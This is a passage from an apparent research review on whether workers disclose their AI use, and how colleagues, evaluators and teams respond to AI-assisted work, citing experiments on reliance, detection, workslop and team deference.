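Workers may hide AI use from some people and not others. A trainee solicitor in the interviews avoided the subject with older colleagues, who she thought looked down on AI. A human resources officer regularly checked her AI-assisted work with a supervisor who did not use AI much himself. If Martin told only his manager, she would know which parts of the report to examine before signing it, but his teammate would still build her forecast without knowing that.

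People who hide their AI use from colleagues mostly fear losing their reputation, or their advantage if others copy the method. With managers, they also fear for their pay and perhaps their job. Surveys often combine these motives. In PagerDuty's research, about 30 percent of workers gave restrictive policies or coworkers' reactions as a reason to keep their AI use private. That answer covers both workers who fear discipline and workers who fear looking lazy. An employer could reassure the first group by changing a policy, but would have to change colleagues' attitudes to reassure the second.

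According to TechRadar, 66 percent of office workers in PagerDuty's survey had used AI tools for work despite believing their employer did not permit them. The share was 72 percent at organizations with at least 1,500 employees and 60 percent at smaller ones. In the Melbourne survey, however, only 6 percent of AI users said their employer banned generative AI. Both figures could be right if many companies approve one AI tool and forbid others. Workers may also be wrong about the rules, since 19 percent in the Melbourne survey did not know whether their employer had a policy.

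A ban changes the decision rule because disclosing AI use means admitting to a violation. Among workers in PagerDuty's survey whose employers caught them breaking AI policies, 48 percent faced formal discipline. If workers who confess can expect the same punishment as those who are caught, *D* equals *E*, and hiding is the better choice unless exposure is certain. An employer could encourage disclosure by promising a lighter punishment to workers who confess, but they would have to trust that promise first.

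The Melbourne researchers suggest that bans may be ineffective. Employees whose organizations banned generative AI were the most likely to report behavior such as uploading company information to public AI tools or breaking AI policies, at 67 percent, compared with 33 percent where there was no policy. Part of this difference arises because the questions asked about breaking policies, and people cannot break a policy that does not exist. Companies may also have introduced bans because employees were already sharing sensitive data. But a ban does not stop everyone, and those who continue have a strong reason to hide their use from their manager and colleagues.

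## Do people use AI differently when others can see how much they rely on it?

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, David Almog of Northwestern University found that freelancers followed an AI system's advice less often when the person evaluating them could see how often they took it. This made their work less accurate, even though they thought getting more work depended on accuracy.

### An experiment with 450 freelancers

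In July 2025, Almog hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork for a half-hour job that paid $10. Each worker classified 50 blurred images. For each one, they chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle", and then saw an AI recommendation. If the two differed, they could keep their answer or switch to the AI's. They knew that the AI was right 85 percent of the time and that it sometimes misclassified images people find easy. *Reliance* here means the share of images on which a worker switched to the AI's answer.

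A human resources specialist then gave each worker a score from 0 to 100. Almog randomly assigned workers to three conditions and told them what the specialist would see:

- **Private:** only the percentage of final answers that were correct.
- **Public:** that percentage and the worker's reliance.
- **Public with information:** the same two figures. Workers also learned that the specialist had received assurances about every candidate's record on Upwork.

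The company promised to invite 30 percent of workers back to do the same task for $20. The chance of an invitation ranged from 22 percent for the lowest-scoring tenth of each group to 40 percent for the highest. Workers did not know this formula, but they knew the specialist had been told to favor whoever would be most accurate in another session with the same AI, so the instructions gave them no reason to avoid the AI's advice.

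The two public conditions had nearly identical results, so Almog combined them.

| | Reliance private | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answers correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers more accurate than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Over 50 images, workers whose reliance was visible switched answers about two fewer times and gave at least one more wrong answer. The loss was small, but the evaluator could see it, and the workers were competing on accuracy.

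Workers whose reliance on AI was visible to others do not seem to have offset the loss by trying harder or by getting better at rejecting wrong advice. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, an increase of 10 percent, but the small difference in first-answer accuracy was well within chance. The recommendations they accepted were no more accurate than those the private group accepted, and the first answers they kept were less accurate than the private group's.

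Almog also undid a random 14 percent of the switches in the private group's results, which lowered that group's reliance to the level of the workers whose reliance was visible. The private group's accuracy gain from the AI fell from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost the same as the visible group's gain of 20.3. The visible group's extra refusals to switch were therefore about as well chosen as random ones.

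### What the workers feared

After the task, Almog offered to post feedback on each worker's public profile and let them choose whether it would emphasize that they were hardworking, highly skilled or confident in their own judgment. Workers in the public conditions also learned that the feedback would state whether they had used AI more or less than average.

Only 11.9 percent of the private group chose confidence in their judgment, compared with 25.8 percent of the public groups, where smaller shares chose effort and skill. Almog concludes that workers fear heavy reliance will signal a lack of confidence in their own judgment. This fear resembles the doubts about independence that observers had in the Duke experiments.

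The choice is more informative than an ordinary survey answer because workers expected future employers to see it. But the instructions reminded the public groups that heavy reliance on AI might worry those employers, which could have steered some workers toward the sentence most likely to reassure employers. Effort remained the most popular choice, at 48.7 percent. In a later questionnaire without that choice, 283 workers rated confidence in judgment the least important of the three traits to show employers in general, but the most important for work with AI. About 30 percent of the workers in the public conditions asked Almog to leave the AI comparison out of their feedback, and in the end nobody's feedback included it.

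Assuring the specialist that the workers had good records did not reduce the workers' fear. Reliance on AI fell by 4.0 points in the public condition and by 4.6 among workers who knew about the assurance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Workers often said that the assurance raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. Almog had expected it to help, because an evaluator who already thinks well of someone should infer less from that person's reliance on AI. A general assurance about strangers is a weak substitute for years of working together, so a manager who has seen Martin's unaided work might reassure him more than Almog's specialist could.

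The workers had some reason to expect a penalty for relying on AI. Those who later scored other workers' profiles penalized reliance themselves, even though they earned more for predicting accuracy. On average, the 93 evaluators added one point for each percentage point of accuracy and subtracted 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance. Accepting three recommendations therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Reliance had a statistically clear effect on the scores of 70 evaluators, and 69 of them penalized it.

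In Almog's model, a worker decides whether to switch from their own answer to the AI's recommendation. Let *κ* be the chance that the recommendation is right and *p* the worker's confidence in their own answer. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches whenever *p* is below *κ*. If the evaluator also penalizes reliance on the AI, the worker switches only when *p* is below *κ* − *λ*, where *λ* is the size of the penalty, measured in accuracy.

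Suppose *κ* is 0.85 and workers expect the penalty they themselves imposed, so *λ* is 0.36. The threshold then falls from 85 to 49 percent. A worker who is 60 percent sure of an answer will keep it, although switching would raise the chance of being right to 85 percent. In the model, there is also a loss if evaluators *reward* reliance, because workers will then accept advice when their own answer is more likely to be right. Companies that rank employees by token use risk this loss.

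### Reluctance without money at stake

Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, tested whether people would react the same way if nobody could reward or punish them for using AI. In this smaller experiment, 220 people did the same kind of task for $7, plus $5 if one randomly chosen answer was correct. All agreed to join a video call of a minute or two afterward to learn their result. Half also knew that the researcher on the call would compare their AI use with the average. No pay or future work depended on that comparison.

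AI use still fell, from 44.0 to 39.5 percent of images, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.2 percent. Of the 110 people whose call included a review of their AI use, 42 felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of the 110 whose call did not. People apparently gave up correct answers and a better chance of a bonus to avoid embarrassment in front of a stranger.

White participants did not change their AI use in response to the review, while participants from ethnic minorities reduced theirs sharply. Almog had not planned to test this difference, and the larger experiment on Upwork found no such pattern, so it may have been chance.

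### Overriding AI to look skilled

*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models how refusing an algorithm's good advice can be rational for a worker concerned about their career. In the model, a manager judges whether the worker is skilled from the algorithm's forecast, the worker's forecast and the eventual outcome. Skilled workers forecast better than the algorithm, and unskilled ones forecast worse.

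Suppose the algorithm is right 75 percent of the time, skilled workers 90 percent and unskilled workers 60 percent. The company does best if unskilled workers always follow the algorithm and skilled workers use their own judgment. With equal numbers of each, forecasts would then be right 82.5 percent of the time. But if only skilled workers ever overrode the algorithm, a single override would prove that a worker was skilled, so unskilled workers would start overriding it too. Weitzner shows that this always happens to some extent. If unskilled workers ignored the algorithm completely, accuracy would fall to 75 percent, the same as using the algorithm alone.

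Under the same numbers, counting overrides is a bad way to find the skilled workers. Suppose each forecast is a choice between two outcomes, and people and the algorithm err independently. Skilled workers who trust their own judgment will disagree with the algorithm 30 percent of the time, and unskilled workers who do the same will disagree 45 percent of the time, so the worker with the most overrides is more likely to be unskilled. Skilled workers' overrides would be right 75 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for unskilled workers, but a manager could learn this only by checking the outcomes.

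In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose their overrides no better than at random. A wish to look skilled could explain this, but so could overconfidence or honest mistakes.

### When a record makes people follow the AI

People who expect blame for a bad outcome may instead follow AI more closely. When judges in Kentucky decided whether a defendant had to post money bail to leave jail, they could see an algorithm's rating of the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Judges could override it by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

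Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Judges already had the risk ratings in most cases, so new information cannot explain this increase. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it if the defendant commits another crime. Albright infers this motive from the pattern of decisions, and some judges may instead have felt that the new law told them what to do.

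Elections make judges' decisions even more visible. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal. The rate of misconduct before trial hardly changed, so following the algorithm more did not make their decisions noticeably better. The study cannot separate the effect of public attention from that of the risk to judges' jobs, because both increased at the same time.

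Radiologists fear lawsuits if their use of AI is on record. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, three of which included supposed AI results, some deliberately wrong. When the AI wrongly flagged a healthy patient, radiologists recommended an unnecessary follow-up scan 86.0 percent of the time if they believed the AI's result would stay on file, and 80.5 percent if they believed the hospital would delete it. The analysis covered only five radiologists and eight such X-rays, so the gap is about two of 40 readings.

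Experiments with mock jurors suggest that their caution is reasonable. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56 percent of jurors sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, and half did when the AI had also missed the bleeding. Nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

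Radiologists' workflow also affects how much blame they get for wrongly overruling AI. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75 percent of jurors faulted a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that radiologists feel pressure to go along with AI because others can hold a mistaken disagreement against them, and that patients then undergo unnecessary scans and treatment.

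### What an override log rewards

Some organizations have to record how people respond to AI. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells them in its *Human review* guidance to log when and why human reviewers override AI decisions. The law firm Burges Salmon says new draft guidance also stresses recording how and when people took part in a decision.

Such a log can expose a reviewer who approves everything without looking. But if managers treat a high override rate as a sign of careful work, reviewers also have a reason to override the AI for show. Suppose an AI system makes 200 decisions, 10 of them wrong. A careful reviewer corrects eight and changes nothing else, leaving two errors. Another reviewer corrects the same eight but also changes 12 correct decisions to look independent. The log now shows 20 overrides instead of eight, but there are 14 errors, compared with 10 if nobody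 had reviewed the decisions. Asking reviewers to explain their overrides helps only if somebody checks the explanations.

The AI's advice in Almog's task was usually worth taking, so his results do not show that extra overrides are always harmful. The AI was right on 85 percent of images, and the private group's first answers were right on 55 percent. The two disagreed on about 47 percent of images, which must account for the whole 30-point gap, so on those images the AI was about 63 points more likely to be right. Martin may know much more than his model about wholesale prices, in which case he will be right to refuse some of its advice.

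Overriding the AI more often could help where people accept too much bad advice. In the radiology experiment, radiologists missed 33.0 percent of cancers when the AI wrongly labeled the X-ray normal and its result would stay on file. They missed 2.7 percent of the same cancers without AI. But pressure to disagree would help only if it made radiologists better at spotting the AI's errors, and the workers in Almog's study did not get better at this when others could see how much they relied on AI.

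It would be safer to judge reviewers on whether their decisions are right, and to hide their override rates from whoever sets their pay. In Almog's experiment, the evaluator always saw workers' accuracy, and workers did best when the evaluator saw nothing else. An auditor could still use the log to find reviewers who approve everything, then check a sample of both the decisions that reviewers changed and those they accepted. Checking only the overrides would miss the errors that reviewers let through.

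## Can teammates tell who used AI, and what does suspicion do?

In Almog's experiment, the evaluator saw exactly how often each worker had taken the AI's advice. Teammates rarely have that information, so they have to guess, usually from the finished work, and the evidence suggests that they guess badly. Their suspicions can also harm people who wrote their work without AI.

### What student partners knew about each other

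*Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use* (Graf, Beinstingel and colleagues, 2026) followed 103 pairs of students who spent a month programming a computer game for a university course. Students chose their own partners, and most pairs already knew each other. Apart from a few supervised sessions, partners worked separately, so each saw the other's code but not how the other had produced it. Three times during the project, students estimated what percentage of their own programming, and of their partner's, involved AI.

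The researchers turned these answers into a score for each student by subtracting the student's guess about the partner from the student's own percentage. They then rescaled the result so that it did not depend on how high both percentages were. A positive score means that the student claims to use AI more than the partner does. The pair's misalignment is the sum of the two partners' scores.

Suppose Ana scores 0.3, meaning she thinks she uses more AI than Ben. If Ben agrees and scores −0.3, the sum is zero. If Ben scores 0.1 instead, each thinks they are the heavier user, and the sum is 0.4. The researchers counted a pair as substantially misaligned if its sum was more than 0.2 above or below zero.

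By this measure, 24 percent of pairs were badly misaligned at the start and 14 percent near the end. About half became better aligned over the month, a quarter became worse aligned, and the rest did not change.

The score measures whether two partners' views are consistent, not whether they are correct. Suppose Ana uses AI for 80 percent of her programming and Ben for 20 percent. Each reports their own share accurately and guesses that the other's is the same. Both score zero, so the pair looks perfectly aligned, although each guess is wrong by 60 points. The 14 percent may therefore leave out many pairs who knew little about each other's AI use.

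Students tended to assume that their partners used AI as they did. In the last two surveys, they rated how often they and their partners used AI for each of ten tasks, such as debugging or writing tests. Their guesses about their partners typically correlated at 0.73 with their own habits but only 0.34 with what their partners reported, and the correlation with partners' reports fell to 0.27 in the last survey. When the researchers controlled for students' own habits, that correlation was 0.16, rising to 0.23. Partners were slowly learning about each other, but their habits were also becoming less alike, so students' own habits became a worse guide to their partners'.

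Midway through the project, students underestimated how often their partners had AI build a whole feature. They overestimated how often their partners asked it about programming principles or checked an approach with it. Graf and colleagues think ideas about acceptable AI use shaped these guesses. Martin's teammate might likewise assume that Martin uses AI to check his reports, when it drafts most of them.

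Pairs that were more misaligned at the start received lower project scores. After adjusting for earlier test results, a misalignment of 0.4 was associated with a score about 1.8 points out of 100 lower than perfect alignment. The difference was about 6 points among pairs with weak test results and close to zero among strong pairs. Weaker students may find it harder to judge AI-generated code on its merits, so a wrong belief about where the code came from could lower their scores more.

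This correlation does not show that misjudging a partner's AI use lowered anyone's score. The final score cannot have caused a misunderstanding a month earlier, but poor communication could have caused both. Partners who rarely talk would probably know less about each other's AI use and also write code that fits together badly. Earlier test results do not measure how much two people talk or how much they care about the course. Misalignment later in the project had no detectable link to scores. That would make sense if partners divide up the work early, but it also means the finding rests on one survey out of three.

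### Recognizing AI from the text

A colleague who sees only a finished document has even less evidence of whether AI was used. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) summarizes older research in which people correctly told AI-written personal profiles from human ones 50 to 52 percent of the time, which is about chance. Training people to spot AI text raised their accuracy only to about 55 percent.

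More recent readers have not done much better. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants were only slightly better than chance at identifying posts that AI had altered, and they rated those posts as no less trustworthy than the human-written ones. Nearly all said they judged posts by content, which the AI had left largely intact while expanding and reformatting the text.

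Some people can recognize AI-generated text. Dibia cites a study in which people who used AI for writing every day identified AI-generated nonfiction with high accuracy and could point to specific clues. The bid writer who teased her colleagues about their AI-generated answers may have had this skill. But even a teammate who has it may not think to check for AI text unless asked.

### What suspicion alone costs

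Readers don't seem to look for AI use by default. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) had 647 US adults read an email from someone called Alex, such as a job application or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all the emails, but the researchers randomly varied what they told participants about the author. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, skill and diligence. The ratings below are in standard deviations from the overall average.

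| What participants knew | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote the email alone | 0.39 |
| Either Alex or AI could have written it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote the whole email | −0.94 |

The first two ratings did not reliably differ, but just raising the possibility of AI lowered Alex's rating by 0.26 points compared with a known human author. That is about a fifth of the 1.33-point drop when participants knew AI had written the email, as if they had put the chance of AI at 19 percent.

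Zhu and Molnar call these impressions overly positive, partly because 46 percent of the participants had used AI for a message in the previous two weeks. However, that figure includes anyone who had used it even once, or only to edit a message. On average, participants had used it on 2.25 of the 14 days, or 16 percent. A guess of 19 percent was wrong about these emails but may be a sensible estimate for an ordinary one.

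By the same arithmetic, suspicion could hurt Ruth. If her colleagues thought any given report had a 50 percent chance of being written by AI, their opinion of its author would fall by about 0.67 points. Readers who can't tell her report from Martin's would lower their opinion of both by this amount, even though only Martin saved three days.

Experience with AI does not appear to make people more suspicious. In a second experiment, which Molnar and Zhu ran with 654 adults seven months after the first, heavy users of AI were no more likely to suspect others. Participants in the first experiment thought that people close to them, including close colleagues, were less likely than the general public to have used AI for messages. Members of an established team may therefore suspect each other less than they would suspect a stranger.

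Scientific readers may be warier. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants who read research abstracts often became suspicious when an abstract had no information about AI use, even if a person had written it all. They expressed more trust when they learned that the author had used AI. This conflicts with Schilke and Reimann's 13 experiments, in which disclosure lowered trust. One possible reason is that scientists expect more openness about methods than most office workers do, so they may read silence as evasion. In a team with similar expectations, Ruth might have to tell her colleagues that she did not use AI, and they might not believe her.

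### Who gets suspected without cause

Some people attract more suspicion than others. The main evidence is from 2024, when AI writing was less familiar. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) showed 940 participants press releases by fictional freelancers and asked whether each freelancer had used AI. People had written all the releases, but the researchers edited half to sound more like AI, for instance by changing "friendly" villagers to "affable" ones.

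Participants suspected AI use in 42 percent of the releases that appeared to be written by men and 35 percent of those that appeared to be written by women. This difference appeared in the releases that sounded like AI. Participants also suspected freelancers with East Asian names and photographs more often than those who appeared to be white Americans (42 versus 35 percent), but this difference was no longer reliable once the researchers accounted for writing style. The researchers found no reliable difference between Black and white freelancers.

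Once participants suspected someone, the penalty did not clearly depend on the person's group. At the Chinese technology company, however, when reviewers believed someone had used AI, they penalized women more than men. Men may therefore be suspected more often and women penalized more, but the two studies differ too much in time, place and type of work to establish this.

The penalty looks very large. Participants who were sure a person had written a release put their likelihood of hiring the freelancer at about 75 out of 100, compared with about 40 for those who were sure AI had written it. But Kadoma and colleagues did not assign suspicion at random, so some readers may have suspected AI because they already thought the release was clumsy. Zhu and Molnar's experiment is better evidence of the effect of suspicion alone, because all participants read the same emails and the researchers randomly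 chose who heard about AI.

Some writers may face repeated false accusations because of how they write. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes a university professor who was wrongly accused of using AI to write emails. The professor thought being autistic was the reason, and said such accusations were common among autistic people. An autistic student who faced a similar accusation pointed to her own "formulaic" prose. These are personal accounts, so they cannot show how often this happens.

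A manager who uses detection software to find out who used AI may make things worse. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 AI detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers and on versions revised by professional editors. Individual detectors wrongly flagged anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of the human-written texts. The same edits raised the AI score in some detectors and lowered it in others. If English is Ruth's second language, the result might depend more on which detector her manager bought than on how she wrote the report. She could then lose trust in the same way as someone exposed for using AI, even if she hadn't used it.

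### When the work really is bad

Colleagues have better grounds for distrust when they receive AI workslop. In August and September 2025, BetterUp, a leadership coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 US desk workers. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), 40 percent had received workslop in the previous month, and each case took an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with.

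About half of the workers thought that colleagues who sent workslop were less creative, capable and reliable. Fewer than half saw the sender as less trustworthy (42 percent) or less intelligent (37 percent), and 32 percent were less willing to work with that person again, according to Accounting Today. Fortune (2025) reports that about a third of recipients told teammates what had happened, so one bad document can make people who never read it trust its sender less.

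BetterUp has a commercial interest in these results. *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* presents them alongside a pitch for BetterUp's own platform, which the company promotes as a way to get better performance from AI. The page also puts the cost at $186 a month "per employee" and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. But $186 a month for every employee would come to about $22 million a year. The figures agree only if the $186 applies to the roughly 40 percent of workers who received workslop. Both also depend on workers' own estimates of the time they lost.

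Recipients were also guessing that AI had produced the work. People are poor at recognizing AI text, so some of what recipients called workslop was probably ordinary bad work that someone had rushed. Dibia found the same confusion in 863 critical reviews of Amazon bestsellers. Some reviewers called shallow or generic writing "AI-generated" without seeming to mean it literally. Others had concrete evidence, such as chatbot replies pasted into the text or an author who did not exist. Martin's teammate would have similar evidence if Martin's report cited a source that did not exist, but not if the report was merely dull.

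The senders' answers do not have this weakness, because people know whether they used AI. *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) reports that, in the same survey, 53 percent of respondents admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low effort or low quality. One in ten said this of half or more of it. Axios had earlier reported that only 18 percent of AI users admitted sending such work. The lower figure may leave out people who did so only occasionally, but the difference is large enough that both figures are only rough guides.

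A research preprint, *Workslop*, gives nearly the same results for 962 full-time desk workers: 52.7 percent had sent workslop and 38 percent had received it, and it took up about 3.4 hours a month. The close match suggests that the preprint uses much of the same data, so it is not independent confirmation. Lockey and Gillespie (2025) provide some separate support in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, reporting that 66 percent of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. Unchecked work is not always bad, but Deloitte Australia apologized in 2025 for a A$440,000 government report that contained several AI-generated errors.

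Niederhoffer and colleagues think people knowingly send coworkers poor work more because they are overloaded and have vague orders to use AI than because they are lazy. Workers who trusted their team produced 61 percent less workslop, and those who felt competent with AI and in control of it were half as likely to produce any. The preprint likewise found workslop more common where psychological safety was low. These findings are also correlations, and receiving a lot of workslop may itself reduce trust within a team. But low psychological safety could plausibly lead to workslop too, since someone afraid to say "I don't understand this task" might send whatever the model produced.

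### Distrust of the work or of the tool

The workslop surveys cannot show how much of a sender's lost reputation is due to AI. People also thought less of colleagues who sent careless memos in 2015. An experiment could separate the two by having people judge good and bad reports, each with and without an AI label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers rated the authors' competence like this on a seven-point scale:

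| | No AI label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Good report | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Bad report | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Bad work lowers an author's score by 3 points, and the AI label lowers it by another half a point. Someone who compared only the author of a good unaided report with the sender of workslop would see a 3.5-point gap and might attribute all of it to AI.

The real gap could be larger if readers judge bad AI work more harshly than equally bad work done by hand. Jeffrey Hancock, one of the Stanford researchers, gives a possible reason in Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers*. He says sloppy work used to take at least a little effort, whereas workslop takes none. Someone who spends two hours fixing something that took two minutes to generate may well feel exploited.

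People who receive poor AI-assisted work cannot be sure that the sender made no effort. In *AI Workslop*, a philosophical article, de Fine Licht (2026) points out that the term "workslop" describes a piece of work and the tool behind it, not what the sender intended. An inexperienced analyst could spend a whole day struggling with a model and still hand over a bad report. That analyst needs training rather than the warning that would suit someone who never read the draft.

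People can also object to AI when the work contains no obvious mistake. Niederhoffer and colleagues quote an employee who noticed that a performance review did not sound like the manager and reused text from the employee's own self-evaluation. The employee felt "unvalued and unappreciated" and gave up hope of promotion. A performance review, like a personal message, is partly a sign that the writer cared enough to make an effort.

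Bad experiences can also give a team a distorted picture of its AI-assisted members. Suppose a team receives ten AI-assisted reports, three of them bad, and ten unaided reports, one of them bad. If readers suspect AI only when a report is bad, they will suspect four reports and be right about three. They will think they are good at spotting AI and that AI-assisted reports are always bad, because the seven good ones went unnoticed. Martin's careful reports would be among those seven, and would not improve the reputation of AI-assisted work unless he said how he wrote them.

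## When do teammates defer to the AI-assisted member?

Colleagues may reject a good report because they distrust AI-assisted work, or accept a bad one because it is fluent, quickly produced and full of references. If Ruth and Martin disagree in a meeting about how prices will move, Martin can get a page of supporting figures from his model in two minutes. Ruth, working without AI, may need a day to answer him, and by then the team may have settled on his number.

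Few experiments have given AI to only some members of a group, so the evidence on deference in mixed teams is limited and much of it is indirect.

### Pairs in which one person had AI

*Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity* (2025) reports the most direct test. Sixty pairs of students at a Chinese university wrote a short press release for an electric bicycle without AI, then another for augmented-reality glasses. For the second, one randomly chosen student in each of 40 pairs could use the AI model Kimi, and both students could in the other 20. Marketing professionals graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

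| | Neither had AI (first task) | One had AI | Both had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 4.98 | 5.65 | 5.25 |
| Average minutes taken | 30.5 | 10.0 | 15.2 |

Pairs with one AI user did best. The comparison with pairs in which both members had AI is more reliable than the comparison with texts written without AI, because those texts were written first and were about a different product.

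The researchers also counted questions and answers. In the first task, the student who asked more questions asked about 1.3 times as many as their partner. When only one student had AI, this ratio rose to roughly three, and answers became more uneven too. The researchers think students without AI were asking and their partners answering, which would suggest deference. But the ratio does not show which student asked more, so the AI user may instead have been asking the partner what to type.

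Pairs with one AI user also had more friction in the second task. Negative reactions, such as disagreement and tension, made up a share of their remarks about 2.8 percentage points higher than in pairs with two AI users. In the first task, such reactions had made up under 3 percent of remarks. So the students without AI probably did not just go along with their partners. But the study did not record whose ideas ended up in the text, and a press release has no correct answer, so the study cannot show whether anyone deferred to a mistake.

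An older experiment also suggests that a team can do well when a few members handle the AI. Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams*, gave 122 teams of three to five people either no ChatGPT, one shared access point or one for each member. Teams that shared one access point did as well as teams whose members each had their own. Among teams whose members each had access, those in which one or a few members did most of the work with ChatGPT produced better results. But the teams chose how to divide the work, and better-organized teams may have been more likely to divide it this way.

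*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) studied workers at real companies who had Microsoft's assistant Copilot when only some of their colleagues did. Copilot's effects on how they worked, such as in meetings, did not differ significantly with the share of close coworkers who also had it. That share averaged only 37 percent even in the group with more such coworkers, so the study could easily have missed an effect. It also did not measure whose opinion prevailed.

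### Convincing advice and changed decisions

Research on advice offers some indirect evidence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people chatted with an AI or human adviser before deciding on a donation. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser. The AI also gave more facts and justified its recommendations more often, as Martin could in the meeting. Yet donations did not differ between people advised by AI, people advised by a human and people given no advice.

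Convincing advice could still do harm. The AI and human advisers recommended almost the same amounts, about £37 and £36, and both tended to resemble the people they were advising. Advice that matches what someone already thinks can do little to change their decision. Martin's figures would matter more if they contradicted what his teammates believed.

A team can also accept an AI-assisted member's answer without thinking more highly of the person. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, showed 50 participants videos of a team meeting that included an AI system. Participants generally rated people's ownership of the work and roles in the team better when the AI was less competent or took less initiative. If this holds for real teams, a team could accept Martin's number but give the model the credit.

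### Specialists at Procter & Gamble

People often defer to a colleague's expertise, and AI can make differences in expertise harder to see. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) studied this at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The published version analyzes 791 employees who spent a day in mid-2024 developing ideas for their own business units. They worked alone or in pairs of one research specialist and one commercial specialist, either without AI or with a tool that used GPT-4.

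Compared with employees who worked alone without AI, those who worked alone with AI produced proposals that were 0.37 standard deviations better, pairs without AI 0.24 better, and pairs with AI 0.39 better. Among employees who worked alone without AI, research specialists leaned toward technical ideas and commercial specialists toward marketing ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Employees who rarely developed products did about as well alone with AI as pairs that included someone who regularly developed them.

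The researchers think AI also reduced the dominance of one partner over the other. Proposals from pairs without AI tended to be either clearly technical or clearly commercial, as if the more influential partner had prevailed, while those from pairs with AI were more evenly spread. The researchers inferred this from the finished proposals, not from who gave way in conversation. Their measure of clustering was 0.564 without AI and 0.482 with it. Values above about 0.555 usually suggest two clusters, so the pairs without AI only just passed the threshold.

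Both partners had AI or neither did, so the experiment cannot show what happens when only the commercial specialist has it. With AI, that specialist could write a plausible technical plan alone, and the research specialist might then lose influence over technical questions, including those where the plan is wrong. This is an inference, and the experiment provides slight evidence against it. In each pair, one randomly chosen partner shared a screen, submitted the proposal and presumably typed any prompts, and it made no reliable difference to the results whether that partner was the research or the commercial specialist.

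AI also made proposals look more thorough. People working alone averaged about 890 words with AI and 380 without. Length alone did not seem to impress the expert evaluators, since longer proposals written without AI scored no better than shorter ones. Teammates with less time than the evaluators might be easier to impress. However, AI users were 9 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth, and people who doubt their own work may not push hard for it.

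More balanced participation does not guarantee a better decision. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. Each member had some information that the others lacked, so the group had to pool it to find the best city. An AI facilitator increased information sharing, mainly by getting the least active members to contribute more, but the groups' final choices were no better than those of groups without one.

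### Rank and AI use

Status characteristics theory predicts that people will defer to someone with a senior title even when the title is irrelevant, and reviewers at Microsoft did rate identical code higher when it was attributed to someone with a senior title. Rank could therefore determine whose AI-assisted work gets checked, even if colleagues judge everyone equally harshly for using AI.

Suppose a manager reads a report closely only if she thinks the chance of a serious error is above 10 percent. She expects such errors in 4 percent of a senior analyst's reports and 8 percent of a junior's, and adds 5 percentage points when either uses AI. She would read neither analyst's report closely if they worked without AI. If both used it, her estimates would rise to 9 percent for the senior analyst and 13 percent for the junior, so she would read only the junior's report closely.

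The manager's rule makes sense if the senior analyst's experience prevents errors in AI-assisted work. It fails if the analyst forwards the model's draft unread, because the experience then has no effect on the report and the manager is relying on a reputation the analyst earned by working differently.

The numbers are invented, and the evidence for this interaction is indirect. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee (2025) studied rank and AI together in 12 groups of three senior members and one junior member. But the AI acted as a devil's advocate for the whole group instead of helping one member. A direct test would give many teams the same AI-assisted report, with an error planted in it, and vary the author's rank.

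### Do teammates still ask each other for help?

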